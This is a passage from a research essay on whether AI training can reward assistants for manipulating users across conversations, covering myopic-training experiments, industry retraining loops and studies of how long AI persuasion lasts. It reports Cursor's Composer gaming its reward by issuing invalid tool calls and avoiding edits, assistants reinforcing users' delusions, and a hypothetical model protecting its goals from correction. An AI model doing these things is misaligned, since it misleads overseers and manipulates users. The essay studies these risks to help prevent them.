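One interaction can also be long. In some of the Claude.ai conversations Sharma and colleagues describe, the assistant confirmed a user's suspicions of surveillance over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, while the suspicions grew into an elaborate conspiracy. If training ignores only what happens after the conversation ends, it can still reward manipulation that develops this slowly. A developer could make training ignore everything after each reply, but it would then also ignore any distrust or regret the user expressed later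 in the conversation.

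## Whether training respects the episode boundary

To judge each of Nora's Sundays separately, a developer can set the discount γ to 0, so that the learning algorithm ignores all later reward. The case for myopic training depends on this setting being enough. Krueger and colleagues tested this assumption on two tiny learning problems, which they call unit tests. Each problem lets a learner do better later by changing its own environment, and the learner passes if it ignores that opportunity.

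The incentive is present in both tests, because taking the chance improves performance. The tests measure whether the incentive stays hidden from a learner that is supposed to be short-sighted. This is hard to tell in a realistic setting, where a learner may fail to pursue an incentive even when it is revealed. For example, a recommender could raise its accuracy by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict, but it might never do so because it can't work out which articles drive them away. The unit tests are so simple that a learner will almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it.

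### A trade with the future

In the main test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect in a kind of prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating subtracts half a point now and adds a full point at the next step.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points a step, and one that always defects averages −1/2. In the payoff formula, c is 1/2, g is 1, and the effect lasts one step. Cooperating once is therefore worth −1/2 with a credit horizon of zero and +1/2 with a horizon of one. The designer wants the agent to defect, because cooperating stands for reassuring Nora.

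Plain learners passed. They used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that adjusts the probability of each action according to the reward that follows it. Carlsmith explains this result with a similar example, in which an agent can take 1 point each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Training favours taking the point, even though a policy of giving would collect far more over the whole run, because the algorithm only learns which action earned more that day. Today's agent gets 10 points for giving and 11 for taking if the previous day's agent gave, or 0 and 1 if it did not. Taking earns one more point in both cases, and no update strengthens whatever led the previous day's agent to give.

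Carlsmith is less sure about algorithms that compare each reward with what the agent expected. An agent that expects about 5 points and receives 10 for cooperating on a good day becomes more likely to cooperate. But with a simple policy gradient, defecting on the same day earns 11 points and is reinforced slightly more. Averaged over the agent's choices, the net update toward defecting is the same on good and bad days, whatever the agent expected.

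In the other unit test, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so zero is the best guess for both. However, guessing above 0.5 for one number makes the other exactly predictable at the next step. That guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but reduces the error later. Plain gradient descent passed this test too.

### How later reward gets in

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training as a second layer of optimization. It runs many learners in parallel and ranks them after a fixed number of steps, called the interval. It then replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate, and lets them all continue. The learners still had γ set to 0 and the same reward, but many now learned to cooperate.

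Failures were more common with large populations and short intervals. A large population is more likely to include a learner that happens to cooperate often, and short intervals give the selection step more chances to copy it. The ranking used each learner's reward on the last step of the interval. A learner that had been cooperating started that step with a point from its previous move, so it tended to rank above a habitual defector. Selection therefore responded to consequences that had built up over the interval, even though each learner's own updates ignored the future.

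To isolate this cause, the researchers replaced the selection step with an outer layer of REINFORCE that maximized the sum of rewards over the interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step. But population-based training had produced cooperation even with one-step intervals, so something else must also have caused cooperation there.

Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between a learner's present action and the state it inherits. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step, so it probably gets the extra point. In their example, five agents all cooperate and score 0. One switches to defecting, scores 1/2 and gets copied. On the next step, the original defector inherits its own defection and scores −1/2, below all the cooperators. If the example continues, selection soon removes the defectors, even though no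 ranking covers anything more than one step back.

Q-learning can make the same mistake without any selection among learners. It tracks each action's average reward and usually picks the action with the higher average. The researchers set γ to 0 and had the agent choose at random on one step in ten. In three of the first five runs, it kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. In the full set, 10 of 30 runs failed, and extending runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps did not eliminate the problem.

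Suppose the agent has alternated between long stretches of mostly cooperating and equally long stretches of mostly defecting. Most of its cooperative moves followed cooperation and earned 0, while most of its defections followed defection and earned −1/2. Allowing for the random moves, cooperating averages about −0.1 and defecting about −0.4. Cooperating therefore looks better, even though defecting would have earned half a point more on every step.

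In the failed runs, both averages settled near −0.07. Whenever defecting looked better, the agent switched to it, began to bear the effects of its earlier defections, and soon lowered its estimate of defecting again. The reported figures are consistent with each other. Averages of −0.07 imply that the agent had cooperated just before 93% of its cooperative moves and 43% of its defections, which requires it to cooperate about 86% of the time.

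This failure occurred when the agent started in the cooperative state with one invented memory of defecting and losing half a point. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it isn't evidence that Q-learning usually fails to respect the episode boundary.

An assistant's ratings could have the same problem. Suppose users who have already been reassured rate a proper review 9 and more reassurance 8, while other users rate them 7 and 6. An assistant that treats each person the same way every week might give 90% of its reassuring answers to people it has already reassured, and 90% of its proper reviews to people it hasn't. Reassuring answers would then average 7.8 and proper reviews 7.2, although every user would rate the proper review a point higher. A developer who pools the ratings and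 trains on the best-rated answers would reward reassurance, even if each Sunday is its own episode. Comparing several answers to the same person at the same moment avoids this error, because the person's state of mind is the same for each answer.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, which rotates learners through copies of an environment. With ten learners and ten copies, each learner moves to the next copy after every step and returns to its starting copy ten steps later. If selections are less than ten steps apart, no learner can benefit from its own earlier move before the next selection. A learner that cooperates loses half a point and gives a competitor a full point, so it falls in the ranking.

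Swapping brought cooperation close to the level of plain learners in both unit tests, and the Q-learning agents no longer settled into mostly cooperating. The effect was weaker with small populations and short intervals between selections. With ten learners and a selection after every step, up to 20% of moves were still cooperative.

The researchers also tested it in a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, one user visits, and the recommender predicts which article they will click and puts it at the top. Users of that type then become more or less likely to visit again, depending on their interest in the top article, and their interest in that article's topic rises. A recommender can become more accurate by learning what users like, by changing what they like, or by keeping only the users whose clicks it predicts well.

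The recommenders were small neural networks that learned to predict clicks. Population-based training, which selected for accuracy among 20 recommenders every ten steps, made them accurate sooner. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and increased the total change in interests. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained.

Faster learning alone could explain faster change, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training, but below that it caused less. They infer that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive. The pattern held when the initial mix of users was roughly even and the audience changed faster than individual interests. They call the simulation an extremely crude picture of reality, and they built the shifts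 into it. The simulation is evidence that selection can enlarge a shift, but it can't show how large the shift would be on a real site.

Context swapping failed here, with no significant effect on how fast or how far users shifted under population-based training. It mainly hampered recommenders that learned without population-based training. The researchers think the method doesn't suit this environment because the copies come to have different users. All 20 copies start with the same users, but one may soon contain mostly sports readers and another mostly politics readers, so what a recommender learns in one copy may not work in the next. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't have this problem because the best move is the same in every copy.

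The shift also has causes that swapping doesn't remove. In this simulation, showing users an article always raises their interest in its topic, whether or not the recommender gains from it. Swapping can pass the gain to a different recommender, but users' interests still change. If all the recommenders push their users in similar directions, each may also inherit users whom its predecessor has made easier to predict.

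Context swapping needs learners that compete with one another, and a company with a single assistant has only one learner. If Nora talks to a different copy of the same model next Sunday, that copy's higher rating still trains the model that reassured her.

### Episodes in name and in effect

In Carlsmith's terms, the intuitive episode that a designer picks can differ from the incentivized episode that training enforces. Every learner in the prisoner's dilemma had an intuitive episode of one step. The incentivized episode was also one step for plain REINFORCE, but it was longer when selection acted on the results of several steps. Similarly, a language model's designer might treat the prediction of each next word as an episode, but Carlsmith notes that training also shapes how the model processes one word so that it can better predict later ones.

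Any process that chooses among trained models can lengthen the incentivized episode. Carlsmith imagines a developer who has 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, then keeps the one that does best in the last game. An agent that sacrificed early games to improve its last one would have an advantage, even if its own learning algorithm scored each game separately. Researchers do something similar by hand when they try several training methods and keep the one that works best. The essay *Non-myopia stories* suggests that this tuning could favour behaviour that is useful across episodes, but leaves open whether it is strong enough to do so. Carlsmith expects it to be much weaker than gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a model's internal settings.

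A model might also come to care about later consequences that nothing in its training rewards. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) calls goals of this kind beyond-episode goals, and argues that goals don't come with time limits by default. A model given five minutes to solve a maths problem might learn to want the problem solved, and have no reason to stop wanting that when the five minutes are up. Nora's assistant could likewise learn to want her to be content beyond the current Sunday.

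The main argument against this is that training penalizes such a goal whenever pursuing it reduces reward within the episode. The maths model would score badly if it spent its five minutes writing an appeal for someone to solve the problem in the next century. Developers can also test for long-term goals by offering a model less reward now in exchange for more progress toward such a goal later, and train it not to accept. But a model that understands its training might refuse the offer to protect its goal from correction. Training also does little to discourage a long-term goal that doesn't reduce reward within the episode. If Nora would rate two honest reviews seven, and one also made her a little more dependent on the assistant, training on that Sunday's rating would not penalize that one.

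Gradient descent might also lengthen the time horizon of a model's goal, because a model with long-term aims would behave well in training to protect them and so earn more reward. Carlsmith doubts that small adjustments could easily make this change. He compares it to slightly altering the connections in a man's brain to turn him from someone who mostly wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the distant future. But he doesn't rule it out, because gradient descent often finds paths that are hard for people to imagine.

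The designer may also want a model to have longer-term goals. Carlsmith gives the example of a company that wants a model to maximize its profit over the next year, but can't wait a year for each training example. It could instead reward actions that an evaluator expects to be profitable, much as MONA rewards steps that an overseer expects to help. The evaluator might miss side effects that actual results would reveal, so the training could teach a different long-term goal from the one intended. Training on month-long episodes doesn't reward a model for anything that happens after the month, but Carlsmith suspects that practice in planning a month ahead makes still longer goals somewhat more likely. Experiments have tested these possibilities much less than the effects of selection.

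### Assistants that remember

Memory carries an assistant's record of a person from one conversation to the next, but memory alone does not make training credit the assistant's actions in one conversation for results in a later one. *MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) tests an assistant that helps each simulated user with 20 problems, one per session. Every user has three preferences for how the assistant should work, such as short answers with the main points at the end. After each session, the assistant writes notes on what it has learned, and it reads them before the next session.

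The researchers trained two models to write better notes. A language model rewarded notes that recorded every preference the user had insisted on during a session without inventing any. The reward used nothing from later sessions, so credit stayed within the session, but the training still improved later work. Adding memory lowered one model's rate of solved problems by 1.03% before training and raised it by 3.43% afterward. The simulated users' preferences were fixed, so the assistant could learn them but not change them.

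*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that learns about each user without changing the language model. It keeps a long-term and a short-term summary of the user as lists of numbers, and these influence which stored preferences the assistant sees. REINFORCE adjusts the summaries using a reward based on keywords. A change induced in a real user could pass into these summaries, much as Nora's could pass into a written persona, even if each reaction affected only the answer just before it.

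OpenAI's finding that memory sometimes worsened sycophancy is consistent with an assistant learning to change people for later reward, but it doesn't show that this happened. Memory could instead worsen sycophancy by giving the assistant information about what a person likes to hear.

The simulated users in *Momento* (2026) change between sessions. Their goals, preferences and hidden states develop over time, and they return to unfinished tasks or change their minds. The simulator tests assistants' memory, so assistants aren't rewarded in training for their effect on users.

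### Retraining on the same people

Credit can cross the boundary more easily when a company keeps updating an assistant for the same users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of a model that plays characters in social chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. Its stated goal was to increase engagement.

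The reinforcement learning itself was short-sighted, because the researchers gave the model part of a conversation and scored only its next reply. Most of the reward came from a program trained on the preferences of paid annotators. Real users' reactions, including whether they gave a thumbs up or continued the conversation within ten minutes, also helped select examples for another stage of training.

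Meta then compared each new version with the previous one by randomly assigning users and measuring their engagement for seven days. The measures included how regularly people engaged and, among those who engaged at all, how much they engaged. Seven of the eight released versions beat their baseline. The largest increases were 8.8% in regularity and 19.4% in amount.

These tests form an outer loop like the one that changed behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma. If a version made people more attached to a character on Monday, their extra messages on Thursday would count in its favour, even though the reinforcement learning scored one reply at a time. Meta also used the tests to choose training methods, and switched to a different reinforcement learning algorithm partly because it produced more engagement. The week-long measurement and its influence on development are documented, but it is only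 a possibility that the process favoured manipulative behaviour, because better conversation would also bring people back.

Random assignment limits the leak because both groups have used the same earlier versions. Any attachment they already have should favour neither side, so only changes during the test week can separate them. Each test also provides a weak signal, since choosing between two versions can rule out only one of them, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts the model after many thousands of scored replies. The loop may matter more over several releases because each version builds on the one before.

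The tests can also expose bad training. Meta's twelfth version did unusually well with the program that scored replies to user messages, winning 70.7% of comparisons, but engagement among real users fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to exploit the scoring program, and adopted a guideline to keep such win rates below 65%. A developer who removed the week-long test to enforce a stricter boundary would have missed this warning.

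OpenAI has a similar outer loop. Before releasing an update to ChatGPT, OpenAI tests it on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use. By May 2025, it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. It hasn't said how long the tests last, so it is unclear how much later user behaviour counts in evaluating an update.

Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, shortens the cycle to hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that the company releases a version of its Composer model, turns users' responses into rewards, retrains the model and can release the next version about five hours later. A programmer who uses Composer every day could therefore give feedback on many successive versions. Any habit or expectation that the programmer picked up from one version would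 still be there when the next arrived.

Users usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit, so the direct credit covers a short period. An induced change could still affect later training by making the programmer react differently to new edits. That alone wouldn't give Composer an incentive to cause the change, unless training attributed the effects of the programmer's inherited state to the quality of the edit, as in the example of pooled ratings. Cursor also plans to learn from longer tasks, in which a user may return only after several hours. One reaction could then reward everything the assistant did to shape the user's expectations during that time.

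Composer has already exploited gaps in how its training scored it. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so the failures didn't count against it. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed through monitoring that edits had dropped, and changed the reward. Neither behavior involved a lasting change in the user, but both show that a model in commercial use can find rewards its developers didn't mean to offer.

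### Credit across sessions

Researchers who train assistants to use memory sometimes deliberately base the reward for one session on results in later sessions. A note is valuable only if it helps later, so a reward that ends with the session may not teach an assistant what to write down. *Learning to Remember* (2026) trains a model to store information in some sessions and answer questions in later ones. The reward for each storage session is the average score of the later answers, plus 0.5 times the share of that session's memory commands that were valid. If four of five answers are right and all of a session's commands were valid, its reward is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3.

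*Memory-R2* (2026) also trains across sessions and addresses a problem similar to inherited states in the prisoner's dilemma. After several sessions, two training runs may have stored different memories, and a poor decision in the run with better memories can outscore a good one in the other. The method therefore starts several attempts from the same stored memory and compares them to isolate the quality of the latest session. It also scores complete runs, so an early decision still gets credit for its later effects.

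These methods reward an assistant for changing its own memory. In *Learning to Remember*, the later score depends on whether the assistant answers correctly, so it can't gain by making a person easier to please. If the later score came from a returning user's rating, the same calculation would credit an earlier session for changing that user as well as for keeping useful notes.

The table lists the two links, credit and induced change, separately. The entries on credit come from descriptions of the training or testing. For real users, the entries on induced change mean only that nothing resets the person, not that an assistant has changed anyone.

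| Practice | Can an induced change reach the next interaction? | Does credit reach an earlier interaction? |
|---|---|---|
| Notes in Mehri and colleagues | No, the simulated users' preferences are fixed | No |
| Changing simulated users in *Momento* | Possibly, since their hidden states develop | No, they are for testing |
| Meta's social chat models in Nie and colleagues | Yes | Not in reinforcement learning, but the choice between versions counts a week of engagement |
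| Cursor's repeated retraining in Jackson and colleagues | Yes | Direct feedback usually arrives within an hour |
| Memory training in *Learning to Remember* | No user's rating supplies the later score | Yes, by design |

Meta's process comes closest to combining the two links, but only through the choice between versions. A more direct way to combine them would be to train an assistant on ratings from users who can change, and to credit each session with the ratings from later sessions. The components already exist separately, so a developer trying to make an assistant more useful over time could put them together without meaning to reward manipulation.

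Developers could check whether training respects the episode boundary with a version of Krueger and colleagues' unit test. They would give the assistant a harmless action that lowers a simulated user's rating by one point today and raises it by two tomorrow, then run the complete process, including retraining and the choice of which version to release. If the action became more common, some part of the process would be rewarding the assistant for effects beyond the boundary, however the designer had defined an episode.

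## How long induced change lasts in people

Even when training credits an answer with later ratings, changing Nora is worthwhile only if enough of the change lasts until she gives those ratings. In the simulations described so far, a researcher wrote the rule that determined how much of a change lasted. To measure this in people, researchers ask the same questions before a conversation, straight after it, and again weeks or months later. The share retained over that delay is the later effect divided by the effect straight after the conversation.

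### Policy attitudes after ten months

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, followed participants for much longer than earlier researchers on AI persuasion, who had stopped at one or two months. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated the position again. The persuader was either a person or a leading AI model instructed to argue from information. The human persuaders included ordinary survey workers, winners of a persuasion tournament, champion debaters and professional canvassers. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, so the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

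In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back. Of the 4,055 people in the attitude experiments, 2,782 (about 69%) answered again. The delay ranged from five to ten months, with a median of ten.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the chat | Effect at follow-up | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
| Human | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | 5% |

The researchers could still detect the AI's effect but not the human persuaders', though the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the AI's remaining effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or about 3% to 26% of the original effect. The interval for human persuaders runs from slightly below zero to 1.9 points, so as much as a quarter of their original effect may also have remained. The AI clearly had more influence left in absolute terms, but the study can't show that its influence faded more slowly.

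People returned for the follow-up at the same rate whether they had talked to an AI or a person, and the AI's advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for who had dropped out. They did not preregister a plan for the follow-up, but they reused the statistical models they had preregistered for the original experiments.

In a separate experiment, people talked to an AI or a professional fundraiser, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, people received another £1 and made the same choice, and neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect. The AI's lead over the fundraisers had shrunk from 14.7 pence to 1.4 pence (confidence interval −2.2 to 5.0). Giving a rating is also a small decision, so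 this result may be closer to Nora's case than the attitude results are.

### Policy attitudes after one month

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment which suggests that much of the loss comes early. UK adults discussed political issues with various models in chats averaging nine minutes. One month later, 36% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained for the first chat and 42% for the second.

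*Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues of research published up to October 2025, describes a similar result for elections. In experiments by Lin and others in three countries, short AI dialogues shifted people's preferences between candidates, and the effects partly persisted for more than a month.

This kind of fading also happens without AI. *Correcting campaign misinformation* (2024) reports a test of a fact-check with 1,841 people. The fact-check addressed a claim from the 2017 UK general election that immigration from the EU harms the National Health Service. Reading it corrected people's beliefs at the time, but the correction had not lasted when the researchers asked again. By contrast, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite earlier field experiments in which canvassers durably shifted political attitudes through long conversations. Those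 conversations differed from the canvassers' text chats with strangers in the 2026 study, so the poor retention in that study doesn't contradict the earlier results.

### Changes that hardly fade

The best-known exception concerns conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo read each description and argued against the theory in a three-round conversation, which took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group discussed a neutral topic with the same model. In the first experiment, the conversation lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control chat did on a 0–100 scale.

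The researchers asked participants about their beliefs again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change since the end of the conversation. The confidence interval for the change in belief over two months extended about 2.3 points in either direction. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original beliefs, the effect would have been 12.7 points, or about three quarters of its initial size. If conspiracy beliefs had recovered as fast as the policy attitudes in the 2025 study, less than three points of the effect would have remained after two months.

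These figures come from the 2024 analysis, which contained mistakes. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the journal *Science* later issued an expression of concern. According to a notice by Phelan for the journal's publisher, the team had applied its screening criteria inconsistently, and an error in merging code had put spliced rows into the public data. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data covering 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The summary of the corrected archive still reports that belief fell by about 20% and that the effect remained after two months. The exact share retained may change a little, but a small revision would not remove the large contrast with policy attitudes.

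Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, also report that the change they induced did not fade. Intellectual humility is a person's recognition that their beliefs might be wrong. For about 12 minutes, 200 people worked through the idea with GPT-4.1, which asked them to explain it, apply it and invent their own examples. Another 200 had an unrelated conversation. The exercise raised humility by 0.187 points on a seven-point scale relative to the unrelated conversation, and the difference was the same 14 days later. Of the 400 participants, 346 completed all three questionnaires.

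The effect was so small that the experiment could have missed the loss of a large share of it. The confidence interval for the change over the 14 days includes a drop of 0.091 points, almost half the effect. A change that retains 40% of its strength each month would still have about 65% after two weeks, so this experiment can't rule out fading as fast as in the 2025 policy study.

In a still smaller experiment, the measured effect grew with time. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) compares a chatbot that tried to shift people's moral judgments with one that did not, using the proportional change in people's ratings in the direction the chatbot was pushing. The gap between the two chatbots was 0.107 straight afterwards and 0.128 two weeks later. The growth may well be chance, because only about 50 people took part and their ratings also rose in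 the weeks after the neutral conversation.

Changes from other sources can also last a week or two in people. In *A video intervention reduces racial bias*, a video reduced bias, and the 97 people who answered again two weeks later showed no significant return of it. They were less educated than the original group, so the researchers adjusted for education. A follow-up this short cannot detect fading that takes months, and a small sample can miss fading that has already happened.

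### What seems to make change last

Costello and colleagues think earlier attempts to correct conspiracy beliefs failed because the evidence was too general. Their chatbot answered the particular reasons each person gave. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) notes that in later analyses of these dialogues, the chatbot's effect disappeared when it tried to persuade people without counterevidence.

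Giving people more information may also help a change last. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) tested a longer alternative to the usual brief correction. Just before the 2024 US election, the researchers gave Republicans a large amount of accurate, politically balanced evidence about how elections work and had them engage with it at length. Among 871 participants, including a control group, trust in elections rose by 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect for a persuasion experiment. The election fact-check in Britain was much shorter, and its effect didn't last.

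But a lot of information isn't enough. The AI models in the ten-month study made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and most of the change still faded. One possible explanation is that news and conversation keep supplying arguments about policy, while someone who has seen why a particular conspiracy theory fails may never hear a counterargument. None of these experiments tested this explanation.

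People may also hold on to conclusions they have worked out for themselves. Mahjabin and Baten credit their result to guided reflection, which made participants question their own assumptions, but their experiment didn't separate the effect of the questioning from that of the sequence of exercises. In *Dissonance reduction as emotion regulation*, 106 people wrote an essay about a proposal and became more favourable to it, by 0.55 standard deviations straight afterwards and 0.50 a week later.

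The research doesn't support the idea that lasting change always requires good evidence or careful thought. If that were true, manipulation would achieve little that lasted. An assistant could soothe Nora on Sunday, but she would be back to normal by the following week. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues expected the AI's influence to fade faster than that of human persuaders, because its long, quick messages gave people less chance to think of objections, but they found no sign that it did. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. The follow-up did not compare how long the effects of the two kinds of claim lasted, so false claims could have lasting effects too.

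Preferences induced without any argument can last a month or more. *The Cue-Approach Task as a General Mechanism for Long-Term Non-Reinforced Behavioral Change* describes experiments that trained people to respond quickly to a cue when certain pictures appeared. About a month later, when choosing between two faces they had originally rated highly, people picked the trained one 66.8% of the time, against 50% by chance. In another experiment, with snacks, the figure after about two months was 56.9% for well-liked items and no different from chance for the others. Repeatedly showing someone certain items, as a recommender does, is more like this training than like a political argument, but choosing between pictures in a laboratory is still very different from using a feed for a year.

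### Why a single rate of fading doesn't fit

The results of the 2025 policy study and the ten-month study don't fit a model in which people lose the same fraction of an induced change every month. If people kept 40% each month, in line with the policy study, 16% (0.4 × 0.4) would be left after two months and about 0.01% after ten. The ten-month study found 14%, and even the bottom of its confidence interval, about 3%, is hundreds of times higher than 0.01%. Conversely, a constant rate that leaves 14% after ten months would leave about 82% after one, twice what the policy study found.

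A change that fades quickly at first and slowly afterwards can match both figures. For example, if 55% of the change disappears within the first month and the other 45% keeps 89% of its strength each month, 40% is left after one month and 14% after ten. This is the same split into a fast-fading part and a lasting part as in the earlier payoff calculation, here with numbers from real people.

The two figures come from different people, however. The 2025 study measured GPT-4o using a randomly chosen persuasion strategy, while the 2026 study used mostly newer models that always argued from information. The issues also differed, and the 2026 participants could discuss several of them. The newer models may produce longer-lasting change, in which case a constant 82% a month could be right for them. To find out, researchers would have to question the same group several times over a year.

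An average of 14% could also mean that everyone keeps a seventh of the change, or that one person in seven keeps all of it while the rest return to their old view. *Reading a book can change your mind, but only some changes last* suggests that both can happen at once. It found that some changes in attitude among readers of *The Omnivore's Dilemma*, a book about food, lasted a year and others didn't. The distinction hardly matters for a training algorithm that uses only average ratings. But an assistant that can tell which users stay changed could concentrate on them, as the assistants trained by Williams and colleagues concentrated on the 2% of users who rewarded harmful advice.

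### Converting months into payoff

These shares are measured over calendar time, but the value of manipulation depends on how much of the change remains at each later interaction. Over a long horizon without discounting, the later rewards total g × ρ/(1 − ρ) by the earlier formula, so manipulation is worthwhile when ρ/(1 − ρ) exceeds c/g.

The table uses 30-day months. The middle columns use an assumed constant rate of 40% a month. The last column includes only the slow-fading 45% from the example above, so its weekly and daily figures would be somewhat higher with the part that fades within the first month.

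| How often the person returns | Retention between contacts | Multiplier at 40% a month | Multiplier from the slow part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 40% | 0.67 | 3.6 |
| Weekly | 81% | 4.2 | 16 |
| Daily | 97% | 32 | 115 |

Frequency of use matters as much as the rate of fading. If the same 40% of a change remains after a month, an assistant gains 48 times as much from changing a daily user as from changing a monthly one. One manipulation in the earlier tables loses three points at first and adds one point, before fading, to each later rating. If the change fades at a constant rate, the assistant never recovers the three points with the monthly user. It recovers them after six later conversations with the weekly user and after four with the daily user, which takes less than a week.

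The slow-fading part raises the monthly user's multiplier to 3.6, above the three needed to break even, so the manipulation eventually becomes worthwhile, though only after about 15 months. Almost a third of that 3.6 comes from the period after month ten, which no one has measured. The confidence interval for the share left at ten months also runs from 3% to 26%, which puts the multiplier anywhere from about 1.6 to about 8. The data therefore don't show whether changing a monthly user is worthwhile in this example.

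The conclusion is more secure for daily users, because nearly all the relevant reward arrives before the disputed months. Over seven later days, a change that fades at a constant 40% a month has a multiplier of about 6.2. Even if 55% of the change vanished overnight and the rest faded slowly, the multiplier would be about 3.1, still just above the break-even point. A training process that rewards an assistant for users' behaviour over the following week could therefore reward such a change in daily users, but would give it almost no credit for the same change in people who come once a month.

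The calculation assumes that change fades with time, regardless of what happens in between. If honest reviews remind Nora why she wanted to save, the reassurance would fade faster with daily reviews than with monthly ones, and the gap between daily and monthly users would narrow. Further reassurance would widen it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues call for research on whether repeated conversations with an AI sustain or build up its effects, since people may have many of them. Most of the experiments here follow a single session, so they can't test this. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) describes repeated sessions with talking AI avatars that promote environmentally friendly choices, and 287 people returned after about two months. But its follow-up reflects the whole sequence of sessions each person was assigned, so it doesn't give a retention rate for one conversation.

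### Attitudes are not ratings

The payoff formula also assumes that people's ratings change with their attitudes and recover at the same speed, which none of these follow-ups measured. A participant who still supports a policy after ten months may not have become any easier for the assistant to please, and Nora could forget everything the assistant told her about savings targets but still be used to thin reviews. The effect on training depends on how many extra points she gives next Sunday to an answer of the same quality.

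Researchers could measure this directly by randomly assigning people to a reassuring assistant or a plain one, then later asking everyone to rate the same review. Comparing ratings after a day, a week and a month would show how large the gain is and how fast it fades. If some people received the later review from an unfamiliar assistant, researchers could also tell whether reassurance had lowered people's standards for reviews in general or made them fond of the assistant that reassured them. A competitor's system would benefit only from the lower standards.

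The closest existing data are about trust. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) collected four weekly conversations from each of 770 Italian adults. Each participant discussed one topic (climate change, anxiety about maths, or health misinformation) with the same model throughout. Before each chat, participants answered questions about their trust in language models. Afterwards, they rated how much the chat had changed their opinion and how human the model seemed, and said how they would split a hypothetical €100 between themselves and a charity.

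Researchers could use these records to trace whether trust rises or falls from week to week, and whether people who find a model more human one time trust it more the next. They can't calculate a retention rate for trust, because participants answered the trust questions only before each conversation. A two-point rise by the following week could be all of a two-point immediate effect or a tenth of a 20-point one. Everyone also talked to a persuasive AI, so there is no comparison group to show how trust would have changed without one.

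The sample is selective as well. Of 2,644 people who registered, 814 completed all four sessions, and the records of 770 passed quality checks. People who disliked the conversations may have been more likely to leave, which would make trust look more durable than it is. The chats also differed from ordinary use of an assistant, because the researchers encouraged participants to challenge the model and told the model to point out fallacies in their arguments. A model that flattered participants might produce a quite different pattern.

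Reliance may last differently from trust. Over a month, Rani and colleagues asked 67 people to judge whether news items were real or fake, and let them discuss some of the items with an AI chatbot. The chatbot raised accuracy by 21% on average while people were using it. But when people judged new items alone straight after a chatbot session, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in week four than at the start.

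This looks like growing dependence, and a dependent user might well value even a mediocre assistant more. But participants also judged items alone before each session with the AI, and their accuracy on those did not change significantly. A loss of skill that lasted from one session to the next should have appeared there. With so few people and only four new items in each test, the study doesn't show whether the dependence carries over between sessions or develops again in each one. It also didn't measure whether people who had come to rely on the chatbot rated it more generously.

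How long attachment lasts is even harder to measure. Meta's week-long tests of its social chat models might have detected attachment, but people could keep using the model throughout the week. To measure how long attachment lasts by itself, researchers would need to record what happens when a person returns after a break in which the assistant did nothing to renew it.

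## Whether simulated users retain change as people do

Developers do much of their training and testing on simulated users because following real people for months is slow and deliberately exposing them to a manipulative assistant is hard to justify. Because of how language models work, a simulated user tends to carry either all of an induced change into the next conversation or none of it.

### Where a simulated user keeps its beliefs

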